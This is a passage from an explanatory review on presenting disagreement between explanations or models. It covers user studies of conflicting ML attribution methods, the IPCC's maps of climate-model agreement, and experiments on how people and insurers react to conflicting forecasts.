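The first and last rows describe choices based on a method's reputation, which participants could have made without looking at the charts. Reputation is sometimes a reasonable guide, since a method's theory affects what its scores mean. But participants also gave "more recent is better" as a reason, and the preference for SHAP on tabular data seems to be mostly convention, since gradient methods also work on neural networks trained on such data.

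Choosing by intuition is more worrying. One participant rejected an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". People look at attributions partly to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and they will miss this if they discard every surprising explanation. Another participant noticed that Gradient times Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could indicate bias in the data. Defenders of side-by-side displays hope people will use disagreements in this way.

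The study can't show how many participants chose badly, because nobody knows which explanation was right. The participants also had only static charts and couldn't rerun the model to test a disputed feature.

Participants handled disagreement at work in much the same way. Of the 14 who had encountered it there, half used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five (36%) had no clear way to resolve it, and two (14%) proposed using a metric such as fidelity. The paper's introduction says that 86% of the study's participants used ad hoc rules or were uncertain, but that figure is 12 of these 14 people, not a share of all 25.

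Users shown several methods side by side may therefore each end up relying on just one. Two loan officers who prefer different methods would give the same applicant different reasons, and neither would have worked out which method fits the applicant's question.

### A dashboard for people without training

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied people closer to the applicant's position. They interviewed nine adults who had all applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at an invented applicant, Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit had received a score of 31 from a neural network with six features.

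They saw three explanations, one at a time. One was a SHAP chart. Another was a counterfactual, which gives the smallest changes that would lead to a different outcome. The last was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For each explanation, Xuan and colleagues asked four questions:

1. Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
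2. Did a given feature count for or against Alex?
3. Would the score rise or fall if that feature increased?
4. What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

No single explanation could answer all four questions, but participants rarely noticed. Four of the nine used the SHAP scores to answer the question about increasing a feature. One reasoned that three features had negative scores, so their values must be too low and Alex should raise them. This is unsafe because, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows, a feature with a negative score can lower the output further when its value rises.

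The participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which held the answers to all four questions. They often failed to correct their mistakes, though Xuan and colleagues had expected those who had merely lacked information to do so. They anchored on one explanation they found intuitive and kept using it for questions it couldn't answer. They used the other explanations to confirm what they already thought and set aside any that didn't fit.

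One participant had ranked the features by the shape of their ICE curves, which don't measure importance. When the SHAP chart seemed to give a similar ranking, the participant took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Another said the SHAP chart didn't make sense and relied on the curves alone.

This evidence applies less well to rival attribution methods. SHAP, counterfactuals and ICE curves answer different questions, so people had at least one right place to look for each answer. In the loan example, all the columns are meant to answer the same question. The officer would spot the conflict more easily, because .25 and −.20 are in the same row, but would have nowhere to look for the right answer.

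The order of the tasks also encouraged anchoring. Participants answered every question aloud and explained their answers before they saw the dashboard. An officer who saw all the columns at once would have no earlier answer to defend. The interviews included only nine people, with no count of how many anchored, so they show that anchoring occurs but not how common it is.

### Whether training or guidance helps

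One reply to these findings is that side-by-side displays are for trained analysts with time to investigate, and the tool evaluations fit this view. Two of XALIGN's three specialists thought they would learn more from it with practice. Silva also developed a library for comparing attribution methods, and its ten test users said it gave them enough grounds to pick one method, or a small subset, to show to a domain expert. The analyst then compares the methods, and the decision-maker sees only the methods the analyst picked.

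But most participants in Krishna and colleagues' study gave reputation or intuition as their reason, even though they had at least a year of experience and could take as long as they liked. They had no way to check. An analyst who can match the baselines, draw more samples and rerun the model with a different debt ratio can find out why two columns differ, but even a trained analyst has to guess if she can only look at the columns.

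*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine. It accepts that methods measure different things and that analysts should run several, but argues that in a clinic their differing results must lead to guidance a doctor can act on. Without a way to resolve conflicts, it says, using more methods "produces ambiguity rather than insight". It proposes choosing, before deployment, an image network whose explanations are similarly stable under different methods. This doesn't help a doctor whose hospital already uses another network.

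The other reply is that the display should explain which questions each method can and can't be used to answer. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 316 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group saw only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't provide the answer, and why. A third group had the same chatbot, but it then showed them an explanation that could.

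Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was that it couldn't be determined from the explanation.

| Help before the test | SHAP, answerable questions | SHAP, unanswerable questions | ICE, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
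| Chatbot explains limits and shows a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had just heard about an explanation's limits did better on the answerable questions, where they would be expected to do worse if they were simply saying "cannot tell" more often. Part of the gain may come from the six or seven minutes they spent with the chatbot, which the first group didn't have. The two chatbot groups' times differed by about a minute, so time explains less of the difference between their results.

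This is good evidence that guidance helps people understand the limits of one explanation. It is only indirect evidence about conflicts between methods, because participants never saw two methods contradict each other and weren't asked to make a decision.

In the loan example, the guidance could be just a heading for each column. If method 1 used approved applicants as its baseline and method 3 used all applicants, headings that named those groups would keep .25 and −.20 from looking like a contradiction. The officer could also see that the comparison with approved applicants is the one that explains the denial.

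Headings work only when the builder can describe the difference between methods in words the officer understands. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can divide the credit for an interaction differently even when they use the same baseline. Both columns would then have the same heading, and the officer would again choose the method whose name she knew.

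## How climate science reports disagreement between models

Officials who plan flood defences are in much the same position as the loan officer. Dozens of climate models differ in their projections of future rainfall, and the officials can't judge for themselves which model is right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has redesigned its displays of this disagreement several times since 2007. Its current maps show the average of the models' results and mark the places where the models disagree, and an online atlas also shows each model's results.

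### Many models of one climate

A climate model divides the atmosphere, ocean and land into grid boxes and uses physical equations to calculate how conditions in each box change. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas, and research centres choose different ones. A multi-model ensemble is a set of climate models run on the same scenario of future emissions and reported together. The IPCC's ensembles come mostly from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which centres around the world run the same experiments and share the results. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes.

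Projections also differ by chance. Weather is chaotic, so one model started twice from slightly different conditions can produce a wet decade in one run and a dry decade in the other. Climate scientists call this internal variability. A projected change means little unless it is larger than the changes internal variability produces.

Unlike attribution methods, climate models all estimate the same quantities. Two sets of SHAP scores with different value functions can both be correct, but the same emissions can't make the Amazon both much wetter and much drier. An average of climate models can therefore approach a true answer, and in many comparisons with past observations, the ensemble's average was more accurate than individual models.

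Katzenberger and colleagues also note that averaging can smooth away extremes, or a response that only a few models capture, and that a fault most models share will survive in the average. Looking at the models individually can also be useful. In one case, outlying forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, led scientists to a previously unknown fault in the data behind the forecasts.

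### White patches and ambiguous hatching

A map of the average change across models doesn't show whether the models agree, so the IPCC adds marks to it. In the rainfall map of its Fourth Assessment (2007), dots (stippling) covered areas where at least 90% of the models agreed on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Areas where fewer than 66% agreed were white. According to *Long-term Climate Change* (2013), a chapter of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, readers often took the large white areas to mean that the models responded to greenhouse gases in very different ways. In most of those areas, the models projected changes so small that their direction could be due to chance.

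Tebaldi, Arblaster and Knutti (2011), in *Mapping model agreement on future climate projections*, proposed separating a lack of signal from a lack of agreement. They assess agreement only where more than half of the models show a change larger than internal variability would explain. They stipple the area on the map if at least 80% of those models agree on the sign of the change, and otherwise leave it white to show that the models conflict rather than lack a signal.

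The Fifth Assessment's Working Group I, which covers the physical science, used a different rule for most of its maps. It measured internal variability as the standard deviation of the difference between two 20-year averages in long simulations of the pre-industrial climate. It stippled areas where the models' mean change exceeded two of these standard deviations and at least 90% of the models agreed on the sign of the change. It hatched areas where the mean change was below one standard deviation.

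The hatching meant "small signal or low agreement of models", which covers two different situations. All the models might project almost no change, or half might project much more rain and half much less, so the mean change is near zero. A water manager could keep her current plans in the first situation but would need to prepare for both floods and droughts in the second. The Fifth Assessment chapter gives the Amazon at the end of the century as an example. Its default method hatched the region, while alternative methods marked the models as inconsistent there.

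One of those alternatives tests whether the ensemble's average differs significantly from zero. Suppose the average change is 2% and the models' results have a standard deviation of 6%. The standard error of the average is 6% divided by the square root of the number of models, which is 1.9% for ten models and 0.96% for 39. The same 2% change would therefore be insignificant with ten models but significant with 39, where it is slightly more than two standard errors from zero.

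This test assumes that the models are independent and scattered around the truth, so that adding models makes their average more certain. The IPCC has instead treated the real climate as one more member of the ensemble, in which case the spread between models measures the uncertainty regardless of how many models there are. That assumption seems safer when models share code and could all be wrong in the same direction.

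Later reports changed the marks again. The Fifth Assessment's Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, sorted every area into four categories: very strong agreement, strong agreement, divergent change, and little or no change. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming used cross-hatching for areas where at least 66% of models agreed on the sign of the change, but its 2019 report on the oceans and ice used hatching for areas where models disagreed. A reader who knew the first map and didn't check the second one's legend could mistake disagreement for agreement.

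### The Sixth Assessment's two schemes

For the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC's *Atlas* (2021) adopted two principles from Working Group II. The first is to leave areas with robust results free of dots and lines. Colour on the maps shows the size of the change, and the Fifth Assessment's stippling hid part of it where readers could trust the results most. The second is that every area must belong to exactly one category. The Fifth Assessment had no label for areas with neither stippling nor hatching, such as those where the mean change was between one and two standard deviations, so readers had to guess what a blank meant.

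The IPCC's simple scheme uses diagonal lines to mark areas of a map where fewer than 80% of the models agree on the sign of the change, and leaves other areas unmarked. The advanced scheme also compares each model's change with a noise threshold, which the IPCC calls the variability threshold. The IPCC's map captions define the advanced scheme's three categories.

| Category | Models whose change exceeds the noise threshold | Models that agree on the sign | Marking |
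|---|---|---|---|
| Robust signal | At least 66% | At least 80% | None |
| No change or no robust signal | Fewer than 66% | Any share | Diagonal lines |
| Conflicting signals | At least 66% | Fewer than 80% | Crossed lines |

The noise threshold is

γ = 1.645 × √2 × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of 20-year averages in the model's simulation of the pre-industrial climate. A projected change is the difference between two such averages. Both vary by chance, so the variance of the difference is 2σ² and its standard deviation is √2 × σ. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so about one change in ten would exceed the threshold by chance in a stable climate.

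If no suitable simulation exists, the IPCC estimates σ by dividing the standard deviation of annual values by √20. If annual rainfall had a standard deviation of 10%, σ would be about 2.2% and the threshold 5.2%. The Fifth Assessment's threshold of two standard deviations would have been 6.3%. The older method also compared the ensemble's average change with the models' typical variability, while the newer one compares each model's change with that model's own variability, which can differ greatly between models.

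The next table shows the schemes applied to invented projections from ten models. In every model, changes due to chance have a standard deviation of 3%, so the Sixth Assessment's noise threshold is 4.9%, and the Fifth Assessment's limits are 6% for stippling and 3% for hatching.

| Change in rainfall | Fifth Assessment | Simple scheme | Advanced scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten +10% | Stippled | Unmarked | Robust signal |
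| All ten +1% | Hatched | Unmarked | No change or no robust signal |
| Five +1%, five −1% | Hatched | Diagonal lines | No change or no robust signal |
| Five +10%, five −10% | Hatched | Diagonal lines | Conflicting signals |
| Seven +8%, three −2% | Unmarked | Diagonal lines | Conflicting signals |
| Three +10%, three −10%, two +1%, two −1% | Hatched | Diagonal lines | No change or no robust signal |

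The advanced scheme marks an area where five models show +10% and five show −10% differently from one where all ten show 1%. The Fifth Assessment's hatching could not distinguish these cases. The simple scheme ignores the size of the change, so it marks large and trivial conflicts the same way. It also leaves an area unmarked when all the models agree on a change too small to matter, although the pale colour would make the small size fairly clear.

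The last two rows show weaknesses in the advanced scheme. With seven models at +8% and three at −2%, the area gets crossed lines, although no model projects more drying than chance would explain. This happens because the sign test counts every model, including those whose change is noise. Tebaldi and colleagues' rule counts only models with a significant change, so it would stipple the area.

The opposite problem arises when three models project much more rain, three project much less, and four show almost no change. Only 60% of the models exceed the noise threshold, so the area is classed as "no change or no robust signal", the same category as an area where models project no change. Tebaldi and colleagues' rule would mark it as a conflict. The Sixth Assessment has therefore reduced the ambiguity of the old hatching but not removed it.

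The IPCC intended the two schemes for different purposes, but the chapter on global projections uses the advanced scheme for rainfall and the chapter on the water cycle uses the simple one. Diagonal lines mean low agreement between models in the simple scheme and a lack of clear change in the advanced one. The lines slope in opposite directions in the two schemes, which is easy to miss.

National delegations who advised the IPCC asked for a legend inside each map and for the plain words "diagonal lines" instead of "hatching". The *IPCC Visual Style Guide for WGI Authors* (Gomis and Pidcock, 2022) tells chapter authors that no single way to represent uncertainty is correct and that they should test figures on the intended readers. Experiments can test whether people draw the right conclusions from such displays.

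### Choosing 80%

The IPCC rejected a 66% cut-off for agreement on sign because it would convey only weak confidence. It rejected 90%, the Fifth Assessment's figure, as too strict for rainfall and for regional studies. The 80% cut-off was already common in regional climate research, partly because many regional ensembles are small.

Suppose there is no real change, and each model is equally likely to project an increase or a decrease. The table shows the chance that enough independent models would still agree on the direction.

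| Required agreement | 10 models | 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 34% | 10% |
| 80% | 11% | .1% |
| 90% | 2% | Below .001% |

With ten models, pure noise would pass a 66% agreement rule about a third of the time. If a set of thirty models were really ten models with three copies each, the same rate would apply. The IPCC notes that the 80% cut-off helps to limit the effect of such dependence. The choice of 80% is still a judgement, and the Fifth Assessment chapter had already acknowledged that nobody can identify these thresholds objectively.

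The size of the area matters as well as the cut-off. The schemes classify each grid box separately, and chance affects rainfall in one box more than it affects the regional average. In one of the IPCC's examples, the projected change in South Asia's heaviest five-day rainfall is not robust in many individual boxes but is robust for the region as a whole. Similarly, only about 10% of weather stations show a significant trend in the heaviest one-day rainfall, yet the IPCC judges it likely that such rainfall has intensified over the world's land as a whole.

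A region covered in diagonal lines can therefore have a clear overall change. Readers can check this in the IPCC's online Interactive Atlas by selecting a region to see a line for each model, the average, and bands that contain the middle 50% and 80% of the models. *Towards an IPCC Atlas for comprehensive climate change risk assessments* (2024) describes how outside users can explore the data at whatever scale matters to them. Most readers get the average and the points of disagreement from the printed map, while specialists can still see the individual models in the Atlas.

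### One vote per model

Both of the Sixth Assessment's schemes count every model equally, a practice climate scientists call model democracy. It is convenient but hard to defend in principle, because modelling groups borrow code from each other and some submit several versions of one model. A group that submits three similar versions is counted three times, as three variants of one attribution method would be in an average.

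Climate scientists call the ensemble an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whatever models research centres had the money and staff to run, rather than models chosen to represent the plausible range. If 80% of them agree on the direction of a change, that doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the real climate will change in that direction.

The main alternative is to weight the models. One common formula gives model i a weight proportional to

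exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)),

where Dᵢ is the distance between the model's results and observations, Sᵢⱼ is the distance between its results and those of model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the two effects fade with distance. The numerator rewards models that match the observed climate, and the denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others.

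Suppose three models match observations equally well, but two of them are identical and the third is completely different. Each identical model has a denominator of 2, because its distance to its copy is 0 and 1 + exp(0) = 2. The third model has a denominator of about 1. The weights are therefore 25%, 25% and 50%, so the two copies together count as one model. With equal weights, they would have counted for two-thirds of the total.

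The formula penalises similar models equally, whether they are similar because they share code or because they were built separately and both get the climate right. Someone also has to choose which observations to use. A model that reproduces last century's temperatures may do so because two errors cancel, in which case its past accuracy is little evidence that it will be accurate for the next century.

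The Fifth Assessment chapter found that estimates of uncertainty varied between studies with different weighting methods because the results depended heavily on the underlying assumptions. It excluded models in a few cases where past performance was clearly linked to reliable projections, such as Arctic sea ice, and otherwise gave all models equal weight. The Sixth Assessment still gave models equal weight in its maps because the dependence between models remained difficult to measure.

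That is a reason for caution about weighting, but it doesn't show that equal weights are better. Equal voting also rests on an assumption, that every model adds the same amount of new information, which nearly everybody agrees is false. Its main advantage is that readers can see how it works and know that nobody has adjusted the weights to reach a preferred result.

The question remains open as scientists prepare for the Seventh Assessment. Katzenberger and colleagues wrote their guidelines partly for researchers who will use the next generation of models, CMIP's seventh phase. They treat how to account for dependence between models and how to weight them as central decisions, but think it may be impossible to set rules that suit every study, because the right compromise depends on the research question.

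### Models that warm too fast

Giving every model equal weight became harder to defend with CMIP's sixth phase, the ensemble used in the Sixth Assessment. Many of its models warm faster than the observed record makes plausible, so a researcher who picked a few of them at random would probably overestimate future warming.

To project global temperature, the IPCC's chapter on future global climate (2021) combined the models with observations of past warming and with separate evidence on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, rather than using the models alone. No earlier IPCC report had made its temperature projections this way. The resulting ranges are narrower than the spread of the models. For the highest-emissions scenario, the chapter gives a very likely range of 2.4–4.8°C of warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100.

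For many maps, the IPCC kept the fast-warming models but compared all models at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, rather than in the same year. These maps show each model in the 20-year period when it reaches that level. A model that gets there too early no longer exaggerates the change, because the map shows only what a 2°C world looks like, and the date is estimated from other evidence.

The method works only if fast-warming models have roughly the right pattern of change at 2°C. The IPCC tested this by comparing the models that reached 2°C earlier than its assessed range with all the others. The published maps show closely matching temperature patterns in the two groups. This supports using the fast models to estimate the pattern of change, even though they are unreliable about its speed. The support is weaker for rainfall because the test compared only temperature.

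Models that warm too fast can still distort maps for a fixed date. The IPCC's illustration of the two schemes shows rainfall in 2080–2100 and counts each model equally. A model that warms too fast tends to show larger changes by then, so it is more likely to exceed the noise threshold. Some areas could therefore count as robust partly because of models that the IPCC discounts when it estimates global temperature.

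### Storylines

The average of several models can describe a future that none of them projects. If one model projects a 20% fall in rainfall and another projects a 20% rise, the average is no change, and a reservoir designed for that average could fail in either case. A storyline instead describes one physically plausible future and its consequences, without giving it a probability. A water manager would get a dry storyline and a wet one, and could check her plans against both.

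Averages across models also cause trouble when several variables matter together. A crop model needs temperature and rainfall that could occur in the same climate, and averaging each variable separately may not give such a combination. The Fifth Assessment chapter therefore suggests that impact studies run their calculations on each climate model's output separately and then compare the results, which preserves each model's link between heat and drought.

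The IPCC also uses storylines for outcomes outside its main ranges. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) plots sea level for five emissions scenarios and shades the likely range for two of them, one with low emissions and one with high. A separate dashed line shows a future with very high emissions in which ice sheets become unstable. Although the IPCC includes this line on the chart, it keeps it out of the likely range because it has low confidence in projections of that instability. The IPCC says a rise of more than 15 metres by 2300 can't be ruled out if emissions are high.

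High-warming storylines do the same for temperature. In a low-emissions scenario, the central estimate of warming from the late nineteenth century to the end of this one is well below 2°C, but the high-warming storyline is well above it. The IPCC's chapter on future global climate describes such warming as, by definition, extremely unlikely. City planners deciding how high to build a sea wall may still care more about the high-warming storyline than the central estimate, because the damage would be so large.

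Storylines are a form of side-by-side display, but unlike five columns of attribution scores, they come with physical explanations, such as unstable ice sheets, so readers know what would have to be true for each one to happen. But somebody has to choose which storylines to tell, and presenting two can suggest that there are only two possibilities. Storylines also carry no probabilities, so a vivid but unlikely future can get as much attention as a likely one.

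### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC uses fixed terms, known as calibrated language, to express uncertainty in its text. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* defines two scales. Confidence, from very low to very high, is a judgement of the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far the sources agree. Likelihood is a probability, where "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Report authors first assess the evidence and agreement, and give a likelihood only if they can justify a number.

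Having two scales lets authors be sure about one part of a finding and unsure about another. For example, the *Summary for Policymakers* states with high confidence that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north, will decline during this century. It assigns low confidence to the size of the decline, and medium confidence to the judgement that no abrupt collapse will happen before 2100. An average with an error bar would have merged these three judgements into one estimate.

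The scales also let authors avoid claiming more precision than the evidence supports. For sea level, the IPCC gives only likely ranges. Very likely ranges would be wider, and the IPCC can't estimate the probabilities of some ice-sheet processes well enough to support their endpoints.

The Fifth Assessment chapter says that it is impossible to derive confidence or likelihood from model agreement alone. Authors also have to consider whether the models match observations, how far they depend on each other, and whether they represent the relevant processes. A finding on which all the models agree can therefore have low confidence if they all leave out the same process.

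The Sixth Assessment's maps come close to breaking this rule. The *Atlas* says that a change "likely" emerges from internal variability where at least 66% of the models exceed the noise threshold, which matches the 66% probability in the definition of "likely". But the share of models equals a probability only if the models fairly represent what could happen, and an ensemble of opportunity doesn't guarantee that. Readers should probably treat "likely" on these maps as a description of the ensemble.

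### When event studies withhold a number

Climate scientists use "attribution" to mean establishing how far human influence caused a change in the climate or a particular event, rather than scoring input features. A study of a heatwave, for example, estimates the yearly probability of such heat in today's climate, p₁, and in a climate without human-caused warming, p₀. If p₁ is 1 in 10 and p₀ is 1 in 50, the probability ratio p₁/p₀ is 5, so warming made such heat five times as likely.

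Different models give different ratios, and studies usually average them on a logarithmic scale because a doubling and a halving should cancel. Ratios of 2 and 8 then average to √(2 × 8) = 4. World Weather Attribution, a group that studies extreme events soon after they happen, first drops models that fail to reproduce the observed behaviour of such events. It gives more weight to the more precise remaining results, and widens the uncertainty range if the models differ by more than sampling error can explain. It then compares the model results with the observed trend to decide whether to combine the two.

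Sometimes the group decides against a combined figure. When it studied the monsoon rain that flooded much of Pakistan in 2022, it found that many models could not simulate the region's rainfall well. Those that passed the check mostly showed a much smaller increase than the observations did. The scientists concluded that they could not quantify the overall role of climate change, but they reported that most of the models and observations showed heavier five-day downpours as the country warmed. Averaging the models with the observations would have concealed that the two disagreed about the size of the effect and that nobody knew why.

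## How people act on conflicting forecasts and expert advice

In experiments, people often react differently to imprecise forecasts and conflicting ones, even when the numbers are the same. If two hydrologists both put the chance of a flood at between 10% and 30%, their forecast is imprecise, but they agree. If one says 10% and the other says 30%, they conflict. A planner who trusts them equally could settle on 20% in either case.

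A tool can present disagreement between attribution methods as a range or as separate scores. In the loan example, the range "between −.20 and .30" makes the score for debt ratio look imprecise, while five columns with opposite signs look like a conflict. The builder's choice could therefore affect what the loan officer does, even though the scores are the same.

### Aversion to conflict

In three studies, Smithson (1999, *Conflict aversion*) compared people's reactions to vague messages that agreed and conflicting messages that carried equivalent information. People generally preferred the vague messages and rated conflicting sources as less credible, although the sources had started out equally believable. When the outcome was bad, however, preferences split almost evenly.

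In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) measured how much disagreement between sources deters people from choosing an option. They asked 100 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to consider a new medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones. Two bloggers estimated the chance of a good result for each. Some participants read that both bloggers said 30% to 70%, and others read that one said 30% and the other 70%. Participants then chose repeatedly between this option and one with a known probability, and the researchers adjusted the known probability until the two options seemed equally good. For someone who took the midpoint of the bloggers' estimates, it would have ended at 50%.

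On average, participants treated the vague estimates as equivalent to a known chance of 45%, and the conflicting ones as equivalent to 38%. They rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when the bloggers agreed and 24 when they disagreed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lower credibility accounts for about a third of the effect on preferences.

Another 195 people considered only the medicine, and each saw both kinds of estimate. This time the researchers also varied who the sources were. The table shows the known probability that participants considered equally good.

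| Sources | Both say 30% to 70% | One says 30%, the other 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Bloggers | 41.6% | 35.7% |
| Doctors | 45.7% | 41.3% |
| Politicians | 35.7% | 31.2% |

Conflict lowered the figure by four to six points whoever the sources were. But participants valued the medicine about as highly when doctors contradicted each other as when bloggers agreed, so trust in the sources can offset the effect of conflict. Reactions also varied, with about 36% of participants rating the conflicting sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones. When the researchers prevented the loss of credibility in a further experiment, conflict weakened preferences less.

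In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain payment and a gamble on a larger one. They were about equally willing to gamble whether the chance of winning was given as a range or as two conflicting figures. But when they chose directly between a gamble described by a range and one described by conflicting figures, with the same numbers in both, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting figures. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023) describe a design of this kind in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, with a certain $5 against a chance of winning up to $120.

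One explanation is that people treat conflicting figures as a range unless they have an actual range to compare them with. This doesn't fit the first experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which each participant saw only one kind of estimate and conflicting estimates were still rated lower. Perhaps it mattered that the sources were bloggers, whom participants already had reason to doubt. Smithson (2013), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, still considered it debatable whether conflict and ambiguity are distinct kinds of uncertainty, though he thought substantial behavioural evidence suggested they are.

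A loan officer usually sees only the display her employer installed, so she doesn't choose between a range and a set of columns. Experiments in which people choose directly between the two may therefore exaggerate how strongly she would react.

### How insurers price conflict

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested 80 insurance professionals in the United States, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined working for a company that insured 1,000 homes. In the scenario, severe damage to a home would cost the company $100,000 in claims, and two risk-modelling firms had estimated the yearly probability of such damage.

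Each insurer set a price for fire, flood and hurricane cover. For one hazard, both firms estimated 1%. For another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. For the third, they disagreed, with one firm estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Cabantous and colleagues varied which hazard was paired with which kind of estimate. The table gives the average premium for a one-year contract, calculated as a geometric mean to limit the influence of a few very high prices.

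| Firms' estimates | Fire | Flood | Hurricane | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | $1,137 | $1,342 | $1,369 | $1,281 |
| Both 0.5% to 2% | $1,614 | $1,620 | $1,549 | $1,596 |
| One 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,479 | $1,758 | $1,765 | $1,668 |

The insurers charged 25% more when estimates were imprecise, and 30% more when they conflicted, than when they were precise and agreed. The 4.5% gap between imprecision and conflict was not statistically significant. For fire, the insurers charged about 8% less under conflict than under imprecision, a barely significant difference in the opposite direction from what Cabantous and colleagues had predicted.

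Insurers may charge more under uncertainty partly because they average the two figures they are given. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which makes the expected claim $1,250 per home, compared with $1,000 at 1%. An insurer who averaged the figures would therefore charge 25% more without being averse to uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected claim from each premium, but they used $1,125 for the uncertain cases, apparently by mistake. With $1,250, the median insurer still added $250 under imprecision and $675 under conflict, compared with nothing when both firms said 1%. Some of the extra charge therefore probably does reflect aversion to uncertainty.

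When flood estimates conflicted, insurers charged a median premium of $2,000, exactly the expected claim if the more pessimistic firm was right. When the estimates were imprecise instead, the median was $1,500. At least half of the insurers facing a conflict therefore charged enough to cover the worse estimate, which suggests that some of them acted on it. This is a sensible way to avoid losses, but a loan officer who did the same with five attribution methods would always believe whichever one counted most heavily against the applicant.

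The insurers' opinion of the modelling firms depended on the hazard. For fire, all of them considered the firms competent when both gave an estimate of 1%, but only 60% did when the firms conflicted. For hurricanes, 66% considered the firms competent when they agreed exactly and 69% when they conflicted. About 72% of the insurers found conflicting fire estimates unusual, compared with 15% for precise estimates that agreed. For hurricanes, 46% found conflict unusual and 52% found exact agreement unusual, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

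Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they can reasonably expect two competent firms to agree on the risk. Hurricane estimates depend on the choice of climate model, so disagreement is normal. Disagreement may also be normal between attribution methods, but an officer who believes a model's decision has one correct explanation would probably see conflicting scores as a sign that the tool was broken.

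However, lower trust didn't make the insurers more cautious about price. They doubted the firms most when the firms disagreed about fire, but they charged less in that case than when both firms gave the same imprecise range. What people think of their advisers therefore doesn't reliably predict how they will act on the advice.

### When agreement misleads

*Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions* (Budescu and Rantilla, 2000) presents a mathematical model of how confident a person is after combining probability forecasts from several equally good advisers. In the model, confidence falls as the perceived variance of the combined forecast rises, so people should be less sure of the result when advisers differ widely than when they nearly agree.

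Agreement between advisers is a reasonable sign of accuracy if they are independent. But advisers who share information tend to agree even when they are wrong. Suppose two advisers each make errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the gap between their forecasts has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the error of their average has one of about 7. If their errors have a correlation of .8, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 6 points, but that of the average's error rises to about 9.5.

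People don't seem to adjust their confidence when advisers rely on correlated evidence. In three studies, Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, varied this correlation. Participants' confidence depended on how predictable the event seemed, how closely the advisers agreed and how confident the advisers said they were. It did not depend on the correlation, although the researchers' model had predicted that it would.

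This is a problem for any display that presents agreement as a reason for confidence. Users who react like Budescu and Yu's participants would take agreement between two closely related methods, such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, as confirmation. Builders can't rely on users to discount that agreement, so they should probably group related methods before counting how many agree.

People can allow for differences in the quality of advice when they know about them. In two experiments reported in *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions* (2003), Budescu and colleagues varied how much information each adviser had and how accurate the adviser's past forecasts had been. People's final estimates resembled weighted averages of the advisers' forecasts, with weights that reflected both the advisers' information and their past accuracy. Attribution methods have no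 such record of past accuracy.

### Reading maps and bands

People who understand each part of an uncertain forecast can still misread it if the display makes the parts hard to tell apart. Retchless and Brewer (2016), in *Guidance for representing uncertainty on global temperature change maps*, tested eight ways to show projected warming and its uncertainty on the same map. Participants ranked regions separately by projected warming and by uncertainty, and the researchers scored each ranking by its distance from the correct order.

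Users could most easily separate warming from uncertainty on maps that showed warming in colour and uncertainty as a pattern. Spots printed over the colours gave the best rankings of uncertainty and the second-best rankings of warming, and users liked them most. Another design, which changed the lightness and strength of the colours where projections were uncertain, worked well for ranking uncertainty but made warming harder to rank. Retchless and Brewer suggest that this could be an advantage if the aim is to stop people drawing conclusions from very uncertain results.

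These findings support the IPCC's practice of drawing lines over a coloured map. But someone can correctly rank regions by uncertainty without knowing whether the lines mean that the models conflict or that they project little change. The Fifth Assessment's hatching caused this confusion, and a ranking task can't show whether a new design prevents it.

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested whether people can see how climate models disagree. They recruited 480 people, approximately representative of the US population, and analysed the answers of 440. Each participant saw temperature projections to 2099 in one of four forms: 22 separate lines, a selection of nine lines, a band covering 95% of the projections, or the same band with an inner band for the middle 50%. The projections were either real or altered to be spread evenly, bunched around the middle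 or split into two clusters.

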